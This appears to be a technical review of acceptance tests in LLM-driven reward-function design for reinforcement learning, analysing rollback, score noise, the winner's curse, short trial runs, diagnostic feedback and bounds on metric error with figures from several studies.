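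| Result | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised average, 7 locomotion tasks | 2.135 | 2.625 | 3.288 |
| Average, 10 manipulation tasks | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.708 |
| Tasks with the highest mean, out of 17 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Shadow Hand | 17.11 ± 2.17 | 16.53 ± 1.65 | 11.75 ± 9.69 |
| Catch Abreast | 0.718 ± 0.066 | 0.657 ± 0.047 | 0.644 ± 0.059 |

MLREF has the best average in both groups, 25.2% and 6.6% above the nearest competitor. Its lead comes from large wins on a few tasks, and Eureka has the highest mean on more tasks than MLREF does.

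The main evidence for rollback is a set of curves showing the best score in each round. Averaged over all tasks, Eureka starts strongly and then flattens out, while MLREF starts lower and keeps improving. Liu and colleagues point to two tasks, Shadow Hand and Catch Abreast, where MLREF's scores stay steady while the other methods' swing sharply. But on both tasks, MLREF's final reward function had the lowest mean of the three methods.

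The curves also make MLREF look somewhat better than it is. Each point on its curve is the best result from three separate searches, so a collapse in one of them may not show. Each of Eureka's points comes from the 16 candidates in one round, and each of RF-Agent's comes from a single step of its tree search.

None of the ablations tests rollback on its own. The closest one removes the whole component pool and has the language model write a complete reward function each time. Average performance on three tasks fell to 73% of the full system's, but nearly all the drop came from one block-stacking task. The score on a bottle-cap task didn't change.

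*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests three choices related to keeping the current reward function until another beats it, but reports no separate effect for that rule. The three choices are revising the best reward function found so far, selecting from all rounds instead of the latest one, and returning the best function overall. None of them clearly helped, but the study's baselines mostly train several candidates per round, so one bad revision does less damage than it would in the bus system.

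### When the record is a lucky score

Comparing each new score with the best so far prevents drift, but scores vary by chance, and the best of many is likely to be a lucky one. That score can then set a standard that equally good reward functions usually fail to meet.

Suppose every revision produces a controller exactly as good as Yu and colleagues' cold-start one, which averaged 1,374 seconds with a standard deviation of 53 across seeds. Suppose also that each controller is tested once on a random seed and that scores are normally distributed. After ten tests, the record will typically be about 1,291 seconds through luck alone. A 5% tolerance then sets the limit at 1,356 seconds, and only about 37% of equally good revisions pass. If the tolerance were applied to the true average instead, about 90% would pass.

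When each new version is compared with the previous accepted one, a lucky score distorts the comparison only until another version is accepted and its score becomes the reference. When the reference is the best score so far, a lucky score stays in place until a higher one replaces it, whether through real improvement or more luck. If the system retries without a cap, the search could stall while it waits for that higher score.

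Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that a lucky early result has the opposite effect in drug trials. In one setting they examined in detail, the first drug's estimated benefit was about 19% larger in the chains of trials that later approved an ineffective drug than in the others. Each trial retests the approved drug on new patients, so the new drug doesn't have to beat the old result. The old result is used to estimate the new drug's benefit over placebo, and if it is too high, the new drug gets credit for a benefit it doesn't have. A reward search that never retests its reference uses the old score as the standard, so a lucky score makes the test harder to pass.

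A wider tolerance reduces the problem. In the bus example, a 10% tolerance would let about 81% of equally good revisions pass even against the lucky record. A wider tolerance is less risky when a system compares each revision with the best so far than when it compares with the previous version, because losses don't compound from one revision to the next.

A lucky record can also make the system return the wrong reward function. Liu and colleagues noticed that when they removed parts of MLREF, the search often chose reward functions that scored well in the short training runs but did worse in the final evaluation. With the full system, the best reward function in the search was also the best in the final evaluation, though they checked this on only three tasks.

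The most direct remedy is to retest the record holder on new seeds and use its average score as the reference. This takes extra test episodes but no extra training, unless the lucky result came from the training run itself. A fixed baseline is easier to measure well, because the designer can test it on many seeds before the search begins. A system can also use both kinds of reference, comparing each revision with the previous version, which lets the search pass through a temporary drop in score, and rejecting any revision that does worse than a carefully measured baseline. For the bus line, the baseline rule would have rejected any controller that did worse than no holding, at 1,607 seconds.

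## How noise and short training runs distort the verdict

The bus system's acceptance test uses only the average travel time from one trained agent in one test episode. Another agent trained on the same reward function would score differently, and so would the same agent on another simulated morning. The test can therefore reject a good revision or accept a bad one by chance.

### What one score contains

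A measured score has three parts:

score = q + a + b

Here q is the quality of the reward function, meaning its average score over many training runs and many tests. The luck of the particular training run is a, and the luck of the particular test episode is b. The test is meant to judge q but sees only the total. If a designer trains m agents on the reward function, tests each one on n episodes and averages the scores, the variance due to luck is:

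Var(a)/m + Var(b)/(m × n)

Running more test episodes reduces only the noise that comes from testing, and reducing the noise from training requires training more agents. In the single-line bus experiment, training one agent takes 70 times as much simulation as testing it once, so reducing testing noise takes far less simulation than reducing training noise.

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variation comes from the reward function. For each of four tasks, they took five reward functions written by a language model and trained an agent on each with the same five seeds, which makes 25 training runs per task. They estimated the variance due to the reward function as:

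(MS_reward − MS_residual) / 5

MS_reward measures how far apart the five reward functions' average scores are, and subtracting MS_residual removes the spread that noise alone would produce. The same calculation gives the variance due to the seed. The remaining variance is the residual, which includes cases where a seed suits one reward function but not another. Each score was an average over the last 100 training episodes, which cancelled out most of the luck of single episodes.

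| Task | Share due to reward function (95% interval) | Share due to seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (find a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 96.0% (66.4–100) | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| KeyCorridor (a harder key-and-door task) | 50.2% (0–89.8) | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| Reacher (move a two-joint arm to a target) | 19.3% (0–69.8) | 23.4% | 57.3% |
| Hopper (make a one-legged robot hop forward) | 7.3% (0–62.9) | 30.1% | 62.6% |

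On DoorKey-8×8, a single training run is enough to learn most of what there is to know about a reward function. The success rates of ten agents trained on the same reward function had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points for ten reward functions trained with the same seed.

A single score on Hopper is very weak evidence about the reward function. The estimates in the table imply that a designer would need about 4 training runs per function on KeyCorridor, 17 on Reacher and 51 on Hopper for the reward function to account for 80% of the variance in averaged scores. These counts are very rough because the intervals are so wide.

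The shares also depend on how much the reward functions differ. Wang and colleagues' language model wrote each function separately, and some were far better than others. Late in a search, when each version is a small revision of the last, the reward function probably accounts for a smaller share and luck for a larger one.

### Error rates with the bus figures

Yu and colleagues' cold-start controller averaged 1,373.5 seconds over 30 test seeds, with a standard deviation of 53.3 seconds. If that average is the reference result, a 10% tolerance sets the limit at 1,510.9 seconds. The table shows how often a revision would pass if its scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

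| True quality of the revision | True average (s) | Passes a single test | At least one pass in five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 1,373.5 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5% worse | 1,442.2 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10% worse | 1,510.9 | 50% | 97% |
| 15% worse | 1,579.5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20% worse | 1,648.2 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The test rejects an equally good revision only about 0.5% of the time, but about 10% of the time it accepts one that is 15% worse. If the designer model writes five such worse revisions in a row, the chance that at least one passes is about 41%.

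These figures depend on four assumptions: scores are normally distributed, retraining adds no variation, the reference result has no noise, and good and bad controllers vary equally from seed to seed. Most of these assumptions make the test look more reliable than it is.

In the actual search, the reference is also a single noisy score. If it varies as much as the new score does, the test rejects an equally good revision about 4% of the time and passes one that is 15% worse about 19% of the time. The chance that at least one of five such worse revisions passes rises only to about 46%, because all five are compared with the same reference, and if that score was high by chance, the limit is strict for all of them.

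Variation from retraining probably matters more than variation from the test seeds, but the 30-seed tests do not measure it. If the two were equal, a revision that is 15% worse would pass about 18% of the time on one try and 63% of the time within five tries.

Bad controllers can also have more variable scores than good ones, which makes them more likely to pass by chance. The experts' dense reward with a holding penalty led to an average of 1,562 seconds, about 14% worse than the cold-start controller, with a standard deviation of 238 seconds. A controller with that average would pass about 17% of the time if its scores varied as much as the cold-start controller's, but about 41% of the time with the larger standard deviation. The second estimate assumes normally distributed scores, which may not hold when scores vary so much.

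### Retrying until something passes

The bus system has no cap on retries, so even if every revision were 15% worse than the reference, it would eventually accept one by chance, after about ten tries on average.

The designer model usually writes a mix of good and bad revisions. Suppose one revision in ten is as good as the reference and the other nine are 15% worse. With single-seed tests, about 47% of the accepted revisions would be bad, compared with 90% if there were no test. A revision that passed would therefore be only slightly more likely to be good than bad.

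A pass that follows many failures is less convincing. The failures suggest that the designer model is writing mostly poor revisions, and the poorer they are, the more likely it is that the one that passed was lucky. GPT-4o needed far more attempts than GPT-4 to finish its ten rounds, so its passes are more suspect.

A revision that passes by luck also has a misleading score. Among revisions that are truly 15% worse, those that pass score about 1,486 seconds on average, although their true average is 1,580. The loss appears to be 112 seconds instead of 206, and the overly favorable score becomes the next reference result.

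Anything selected for a good noisy score will, on average, turn out worse than that score. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculated its size for systems that keep a change only if it scores better. If a change lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the noise, its score is unbiased before selection, but among the cases that pass, the score is too high by an average of about 1.53 standard deviations.

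Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions for question classification, banking queries and school mathematics. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 items that played no part in the selection.

When the loop used 16 items for selection, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The results were most worrying for loops that started with an already competent instruction. With 16 items, their scores rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks entirely through luck, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

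These loops edit instructions and allow no tolerance, so their numbers don't carry over to reward design. The same mechanism still applies, and in reward design the results also depend on the luck of training. Hu and Tang's loops reused the same items in every generation, which lets a search adapt to them. A reward search that reuses a test seed has the same problem. Yu and colleagues state that the seed differed in each training and test episode, but their round-by-round curves all show seed 70. If rewards were selected on that seed, that would help explain why the cold-start controller's lead over the experts' dense reward was so much larger on seed 70 than over 30 seeds, though chance could also produce the difference.

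### Better tests for the same loop

Averaging over five test seeds reduces the standard deviation in the bus example from 53 to 24 seconds. A revision that is 15% worse then passes about 0.2% of the time instead of 10%, and the share of accepted revisions that are bad drops from 47% to about 2% in the mixture above. A revision that is exactly 10% worse still passes half the time, because it is right at the acceptance limit and averaging doesn't change that limit.

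Testing both versions on the same seeds also helps when a difficult morning slows both controllers, because the shared difficulty cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. But better testing can't remove the luck of the training run. If one agent happened to train badly, testing it on 30 seeds measures its performance precisely without showing whether the reward function or an unlucky run was responsible.

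**A confidence bound.** Instead of asking whether the average score is within the limit, the test can ask whether the data rule out a true average beyond it. With five seeds and a known standard deviation, a one-sided 95% bound requires:

average + 1.645 × 53.3/√5 ≤ 1,510.9

The average must therefore be at most 1,471.6 seconds. A revision that is exactly 10% worse now passes 5% of the time, and an equally good one still nearly always passes. With a single seed, the same rule would reject about 18% of equally good revisions, so a confidence bound works well only with enough data. If the designer estimates the standard deviation from the same five scores, the multiplier should be 2.13 instead of 1.645.

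Even with a 95% confidence bound, a revision that is 10% worse has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Raising the bound to 99% for each try lowers that chance to about 5%. The number of tries still needs a cap, because at any fixed confidence level the chance of a lucky pass approaches 100% as the tries add up. When the tries run out, the safe choice is to keep the last accepted version.

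Stricter tests can reject useful changes. Hu and Tang compared simple keep-if-better selection with three stricter rules: a significance test, a rule based on data from pilot runs, and a rule that chose the best rewrite on half the items and confirmed it on the other half. None of the stricter rules improved the final result over whole runs. They made better individual decisions on fresh data, but mainly by accepting fewer changes. The significance test did particularly badly on question classification, where it rejected so many useful changes that it finished 7 and 12 points behind the simple rule with two different models. A tolerance rejects fewer useful changes than a significance test of this kind, because it doesn't require evidence that each revision is an improvement.

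The most reliable remedy in Hu and Tang's study keeps the acceptance rule unchanged and scores the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop never used. This took a tenth as much compute as the loop's own evaluations with 16 items, and it removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as many real gains.

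*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) re-tested reward functions with new training seeds, although no language model wrote the functions. Each was a set of twelve numbers that controlled small bonuses for seeing new views, picking up and dropping objects, and opening doors or boxes. CMA-ES, which uses earlier scores to decide where to search next, and random search each tried 120 candidates. Metoyer scored every candidate with three training seeds on each of two tasks, then retrained the top three from each method with ten new seeds per task.

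| Search method | Scores during the search | Scores on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist beat every random-search finalist. On fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists did worse and ranked below every random-search finalist, and the one that had ranked first fell behind the runner-up.

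Metoyer suggests that the winner's curse explains the CMA-ES drop. The curse can't explain the whole table, because the random-search finalists were also selected as the best of 120 noisy scores, and they all improved. Candidates in the same batch shared their seeds, so an unlucky set of seeds could have lowered the scores of a whole batch, but this is only a guess. Either way, three training seeds per task were too few to rank the finalists.

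A re-test is unbiased only if its scores aren't used to select a winner. Metoyer used the ten-seed scores to choose a winner from each method, which slightly inflated those scores too, so the final comparison used a third set of seeds.

### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions have a similar problem. Participants submit predictions again and again, see their score on a public leaderboard and adjust their next entry. After enough submissions, an entry can fit the quirks of the leaderboard's test data without being any better on new data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reports an improvement only if it exceeds a set step η. With lower scores being better, it works like this:

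```
best = infinity
for each submission:
    score it on the fixed test data
    if score < best - η:
        best = score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η
    report best
```

If a submission doesn't beat the previous best score by more than η, the participant sees only that previous score and can't tell how close the submission came. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best score can improve only about 1/η times. The reported scores therefore reveal very little about the test data, however many entries a participant submits.

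Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with k submissions, n test cases and a suitable step, the gap between the reported best score and the true best is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard that reports every score, the gap can grow as fast as √(k/n).

They demonstrated the difference with a simple attack. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance and combines them by majority vote. In simulations with 4,000 test labels, the ordinary leaderboard showed steady progress even though the combined entry was no better than guessing on new data. The Ladder's score stayed within what chance would produce, because each lucky record makes the next one harder to reach.

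Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. An entry must beat the best score so far by more than one standard error of the difference, calculated case by case on the same test data. A single equally good entry would meet this mild requirement about 15% of the time.

The Ladder requires a gain, so it is stricter than an acceptance test with a tolerance, which allows a loss. A reward search can use the tolerance to choose which version to build on, and the Ladder to determine which results count as progress and which version to return at the end.

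The proof, however, is of little use for this kind of search. For ten submissions and a step of 0.1, it requires several thousand test cases to guarantee an error below 0.2 with 95% confidence. It also assumes that the participant sees only the reported score. The bus system's analyzer receives far more detail, which gives the search more to adapt to. The Ladder also doesn't account for luck in training, because it treats each submission as a finished product.

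### Short trial runs

Training an agent fully on every revision takes a lot of compute, so many systems judge revisions after a short trial run and save full training for the final choice. Short runs add noise and can also add bias. A reward function that gives quick early progress may look best after a short run but lead to a worse policy in the end. More seeds can't correct this bias, because the same wrong function comes out ahead with every seed. MLREF's short runs showed signs of this bias in tests that removed parts of the system.

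The right length for a trial run is hard to know in advance. When Wang and colleagues varied the length on KeyCorridor, the final success rate was 49% with trials of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800, though each figure comes from only three seeds.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied when a short comparison can be trusted. Its protocol, RHyVE, starts with a small set of candidate reward functions, usually three. At several points in training, it saves a checkpoint of the policy and the rest of the training state. It then copies the checkpoint once for each candidate, trains each copy briefly with that candidate, and scores all the copies on the same metric. As in LLM-ALSO, the shared starting point keeps the comparison fair.

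Unlike an acceptance test, the comparison shows only which reward function helps the current policy most over the next stretch of training. A different one can become best as the policy improves.

Wu and colleagues tested when the verdict is reliable by repeating the comparisons and recording how often the same candidate won. They counted a comparison as informative if the most frequent winner won at least 75% of the repeats and the lower 95% confidence bound on its lead was above 0.01. They ran the test on FrankaCabinet, a simulated task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, with four checkpoints and four lengths of trial run.

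At the earliest checkpoint, none of the four trial lengths gave an informative result, because the policy was still so weak that it rarely reached the situations where the reward functions differ. At the next checkpoint, only the two longer trials were informative.

The other results fit less neatly with Wu and colleagues' summary that rankings become informative once the policy is competent enough. Only 5 of the 16 combinations met the criterion, and none of them was at the last checkpoint, where the policy had trained longest. At the third checkpoint, one candidate had an informative win in trials of both 50 and 100 updates, but a different candidate had one in trials of 400. A short trial can therefore produce a stable winner that loses in a longer trial. One precaution that takes little compute is to compare candidates at two trial lengths and trust the result only if both produce the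 same winner.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether changing the reward function during training helps. One group of agents trained from the start on a reward function close to the task's real goal. Another first trained briefly on a dense reward function and then switched. Each group had eight seeds.

| Training schedule | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
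| Short warm-up, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Task reward from the start, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |

The short warm-up had the highest peak score and kept far more of it to the end. But the peak result is weak evidence, because agents with no warm-up peaked anywhere from 0 to 0.689 depending on the seed, the warm-up had the higher peak on only five of the eight seeds, and a paired test gave p = 0.305. The last row adds as much training as the comparisons would have used. This extra training closed about 70% of the gap in peak scores but did not improve the final score, where the advantage of the warm-up looks more convincing.

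The short warm-up had mixed results with reward functions written by language models. It raised the average peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. On BallBalance, a task with a dense reward, every schedule reached the maximum score, so the warm-up made no difference to the peak.

RHyVE's most useful idea for acceptance tests is that a test can abstain as well as accept or reject. If one candidate wins consistently from the first informative checkpoint onwards, RHyVE uses it throughout. If a stable early winner later gives way to another stable winner, RHyVE switches from the first to the second. If the winner keeps changing or the lead is negligible, RHyVE abstains and does not switch.

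Results from simpler rules suggest why abstaining is worthwhile. Wu and colleagues tested three methods that chose a new reward function during training based on recent results. Their average peaks were 0.051, 0.092 and 0.113, all well below the 0.215 from never switching. In a bus-style search, abstaining would mean keeping the current reward function and running more seeds or a longer trial before deciding, whereas the existing algorithm has to pass or fail every score.

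## What the designer model is told after a rejection

Rejecting a bad revision keeps it out of the search, but the search makes progress only if the next attempt is better. That depends partly on what the designer model is told about the failure.

The designer model gets at least a score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists the feedback used by 12 methods. Two send only a score, and eight include statistics on the separate components of the reward. Some add recordings of the agent's behaviour or a written critique, and Yu and colleagues' refiner adds the rejected code as an example to avoid.

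More detailed feedback doesn't reliably help the designer model. Eureka did worse without statistics on each reward component, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested component feedback on nine tasks and found no clear benefit. Summarising the feedback helped, as did keeping the last four conversation turns in the prompt.

A diagnosis can give the designer model the cause of a failure, which the score leaves out. A success rate of 5% might mean that the agent is collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task, or that it never receives a bonus, and the two problems need opposite fixes. Wang and colleagues built their system around this idea, treating reward design as debugging.

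### Three kinds of faulty reward function

Most of the experiments use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that includes the DoorKey tasks. Reaching the goal in DoorKey earns a reward of about 1. The designer model (Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments) writes code that adds bonuses along the way, a technique called *reward shaping*.

Wang and colleagues labelled 49 revised reward functions. They judged that 23 had reward flooding, 17 reflected a misunderstanding of the interface, and one had shaping that was too weak. The other eight had mixed faults or none.

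*Reward flooding* means paying a bonus so often that it drowns out the reward for finishing. One first draft contained a bonus like this:

```
if has_key and not door_open:
    reward += 0.01      # on every step
```

The agent earns this bonus for holding the key and loses it by opening the door. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, 0.01 per step is worth up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent that walked in circles for 0.02 per forward step could earn up to twice that.

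The usual fix is to give each bonus only once, which caps the total bonus no matter how long the agent takes. Wang and colleagues relate this to a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. If Φ assigns a value to every state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward never changes which policy is best. One-time bonuses only roughly fit this form, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

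*Misunderstanding the interface* means writing code that assumes something false about the environment, such as a field that doesn't exist:

```
if info.get("has_key"):     # no such field
    reward += 0.2           # never runs
```

Python returns an empty value here instead of an error, so the function passes a check for crashes. Another mistake is reading MiniGrid's action numbers as compass directions, when 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward".

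*Weak shaping* means that the bonuses are too small to affect learning:

```
if first_time_holding_key:
    reward += 0.001
```

This fault may have been rare because the prompt recommended bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3.

A reward can also be too weak because of the way its terms combine. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints a reward that Claude wrote for a simulated humanoid, which includes the term

3.5 × tanh(forward speed) × uprightness × heading

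A robot that scores 0.3 for both uprightness and heading receives only 9% of the reward for its speed. Standing still in perfect posture earns up to 2.3 per step from other terms, while ending the episode early incurs a penalty of 8. The paper suggests that this design may stop the robot from discovering how to walk.

### The loop and its warnings

In each round, Wang and colleagues' system trains an agent for 500 episodes with the current reward function. If the success rate reaches 95%, the revisions stop. Otherwise the designer model receives the code, the success rate, the mean reward, any automatic warnings and a fixed list of common failures. After at most three revisions, the system trains a new agent for 3,000 episodes with the latest function.

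The 95% threshold is absolute, so it can't drift or be distorted by a lucky earlier score. But it also doesn't adjust for task difficulty. On UnlockPickup, where no method averaged more than about 24%, almost every reward function counts as a failure. On FourRooms, agents with no shaping succeeded slightly more often than agents with refined rewards (27.2% against 23.3%), but the loop doesn't compare the two and so can't detect this.

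The warnings follow simple rules:

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean shaped reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean shaped reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Learning plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, with less than 5 points of improvement after more than 1,000 episodes |

The plateau warning can never appear in the standard set-up, because the trial runs last only 500 episodes.

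No rule checks for a misunderstood interface, although it was one of the two main faults. A bonus that the agent can never collect may leave both numbers near zero and trigger the "too weak" warning. The designer model might then increase the bonus, which would change nothing.

The reward-hacking rule can also flag real progress. Suppose a reward function gives 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door. An agent that always opens the door but reaches the goal only 10% of the time averages a reward of about 0.6, so it triggers the warning even though it has learned two of the three steps.

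Wang and colleagues show one search on DoorKey-8×8. The first draft, which included the bonus for holding the key, reached 29% success in its trial run. The first revision removed this faulty bonus and reached 67%, and the second reached 78%. Full training on the final version reached 99%. Success was above 20% in every trial, so by the published rules no warning would have appeared, and the designer model had only the code, the numbers and the fixed list to work from.

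Wang and colleagues' explanation of the final function is also partly wrong. They say it tracks the agent's progress across the grid to guide exploration. The printed code records the furthest position reached but never uses it in the reward.

### What the results and controls show

The main results come from ten seeds per method. The table gives the average success rate on the two tasks that Wang and colleagues studied most closely.

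| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First draft, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| First draft, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revised using scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using scores and the fixed failure list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using scores, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three first drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
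| Written by hand | 100.0% | 29.2% |

The full method improves greatly on the first draft for both tasks. On DoorKey-8×8, the first drafts did no better when their agents trained for as many episodes as the full method used in total, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. On KeyCorridor, extra training alone closed more than 40% of the gap to the full method.

The KeyCorridor result of 86.7% also looks unusually good. Wang and colleagues ran the full method on this task in five other experiments, with three to ten seeds each and slightly different settings in some cases. The averages were much lower, at 71%, 55%, 53%, 47% and 40%. Overall, these results are close to what the first drafts achieved with extra training.

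Scores alone were poor feedback. The designer model was told the success rate, the mean reward and that the results were suboptimal, but not what might be wrong. On KeyCorridor, the revised functions did worse on average than unrevised first drafts, though ten seeds are too few to be sure of the difference.

Most of the benefit of the richer feedback seems to come from the fixed list. Adding it to the scores raised success on KeyCorridor from 11.5% to 70.7%. Adding the warnings raised it another 16 points there and 10 on DoorKey-8×8, but both differences are within the noise. Nearly all of the DoorKey-8×8 difference comes from one search without warnings that ended at 1% success. The other nine averaged about 97%, almost the same as the full method. The warnings may help in an occasional hard case, but one failed search is too little evidence to show that.

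Wang and colleagues also removed each warning in turn, with three seeds per test. Without the reward-hacking warning, the KeyCorridor score rose from 71% to 100%, which they attribute to the removal of false alarms. But the score fell from 71% to 18% without the plateau warning, even though that warning could never have appeared. Chance alone can evidently move a three-seed average by more than 50 points, so the gain without the reward-hacking warning is weak evidence that the warning did harm.

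If most of the improvement comes from a fixed list, the designer model could have that list from the start. A later test gave one-shot generation the same information as refinement. It covered Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks, with ten paired seeds. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the direction of the effect varied by model and task. Much of the original advantage may have come from giving the revisions better instructions than the first draft, although ten seeds could miss a moderate benefit from refinement itself.

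### Why the warnings misfire on locomotion

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on two simulated robots that learn to move forward, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks measure performance by total reward and have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero in every run. Mean reward was around 2,000, far above the warning threshold of 0.5. The reward-hacking warning therefore appeared every time, and the designer model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

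For these tasks, they replaced the rules with a comparison between the two halves of the trial run. The system warned of a decline if the average return in the second half was below 90% of the first, and of stagnation if the two were within 5%. This stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve performance:

| Method | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, no revision | 2,190 | 485 |
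| Revised with the original warnings | 2,040 | 525 |
| Revised with the new warnings | 2,215 | 472 |

On Hopper, the original warnings even had the highest average of the three, so there is little evidence of how much the false alarms harmed the final agents. Longer training mattered far more. The Hopper agent reached 882 with the default reward and 1,600 episodes, the total used by the original refinement method. Diagnosing the reward function can't help much when the agent mainly needs more training. This fits the variance decomposition, in which the reward function accounted for little of the variation on Hopper.

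### Revising or drawing again

Instead of revising a rejected function, a system can ask for several fresh ones and keep the best. If each fresh draft works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This simple model predicts Wang and colleagues' results fairly well. Their first drafts on DoorKey-8×8 tended to work almost perfectly or hardly at all, so the average of 58.3% is a reasonable estimate of p. At least one of three drafts should then succeed about 93% of the time, and the best of three averaged 92.3%. For KeyCorridor, the prediction is 67% and the result was 60.1%.

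Suppose that a revision repairs a failed function with probability q, and that a fresh draft works with probability p. If the system can recognise a working function, revising is better than writing a fresh draft when q is greater than p. Useful feedback raises q. Fresh drafts have the advantage when the designer model already writes good functions fairly often, and the system can also train with several of them in parallel.

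Wang and colleagues tested a small population method that generated two reward functions, chose the better one and made two revisions of it using only the scores. It gave all four functions a trial run and fully trained the best. Using four language model calls and 4,500 episodes, the same as diagnostic refinement, the population method averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 against 94.6% for diagnostic refinement, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor against 46.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The population method may benefit from never fully training an untested function, which the diagnostic loop can do.

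*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a larger comparison, which used Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks and split a fixed number of candidates between fresh drafts and rounds of revision. With 16 candidates, the split made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), 16 fresh drafts did worst and more rounds of revision did better. But with 80 candidates, one round of 80 fresh drafts did at least as well as five rounds of 16. Feedback seems to matter most when there are few candidates and the task is hard.

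Results also depend on the task in other kinds of program search. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared independent sampling with three methods that revise earlier programs, using five tasks. A revision used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as a fresh sample. With equal token budgets, revision outperformed sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that a long series of improvements to a good program helps on this task.

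*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found the same pattern on that problem. Showing the language model some of its earlier working programs led to a result about 9% better than independent sampling with the same $20 budget. But independent sampling matched or beat a much more complex revision system on four of nine mathematical problems.

Token use matters less in reward design, where training the agents usually takes most of the compute. It is fairer there to compare the methods using equal numbers of candidates, which is slightly more favorable to revision. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared them this way on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. With 64 candidates per search, revision kept finding better programs, while fresh sampling gained little after the first draws.

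Some revisions don't need a language model. Late in a search, most changes only adjust the weights of existing terms, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Mo (2026) makes these adjustments with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose which values to try next, and reports better performance than when the language model chooses them. Mo tunes each term separately, which could be a problem when terms interact, as the holding penalty did in the bus system.

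For a system with an acceptance test, the evidence favours listing known failure types in the first prompt, generating a few reward functions and revising the best. Revising a rejected function is better than starting again when new drafts keep failing for the same reason and the feedback identifies that reason, or when the task needs many improvements in sequence. If a fair share of new drafts already work and the score reliably identifies them, generating several and keeping the best is simpler and probably about as good. On a task as noisy as Hopper, the system should first retest the rejected function, because the next draft may score higher only by luck.

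## What a pass implies when the metric is not the true objective

An acceptance test protects the true objective only to the extent that the metric tracks it. Even if the designer tests every policy on enough seeds to remove the noise, a revision can pass and still leave the people who commissioned the system worse off. How much worse depends on how far the metric can diverge from the objective.

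### A bound on the loss

Let F(π) be the metric score of a policy π and G(π) its value on the true objective, on the same scale and with higher being better. Suppose the two differ by at most e for every policy the search considers. A test with tolerance d accepts a new policy if F(new) ≥ F(old) − d. After a pass:

```
G(new) ≥ F(new) − e          (metric error on the new policy)
       ≥ F(old) − d − e      (the new policy passed)
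       ≥ G(old) − d − 2e     (metric error on the old policy)
```

The true objective has therefore fallen by at most d + 2e. The error counts twice because the metric may overrate the new policy and underrate the old one. An error that is the same for every policy cancels in the comparison.

By the same reasoning, if the metric rises by more than 2e, the objective must have risen too, but if the metric rises by less, the objective may have fallen.

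When each version is compared with the previous one, n passes allow the metric to fall by nd in total, so:

G(n) ≥ G(0) − nd − 2e

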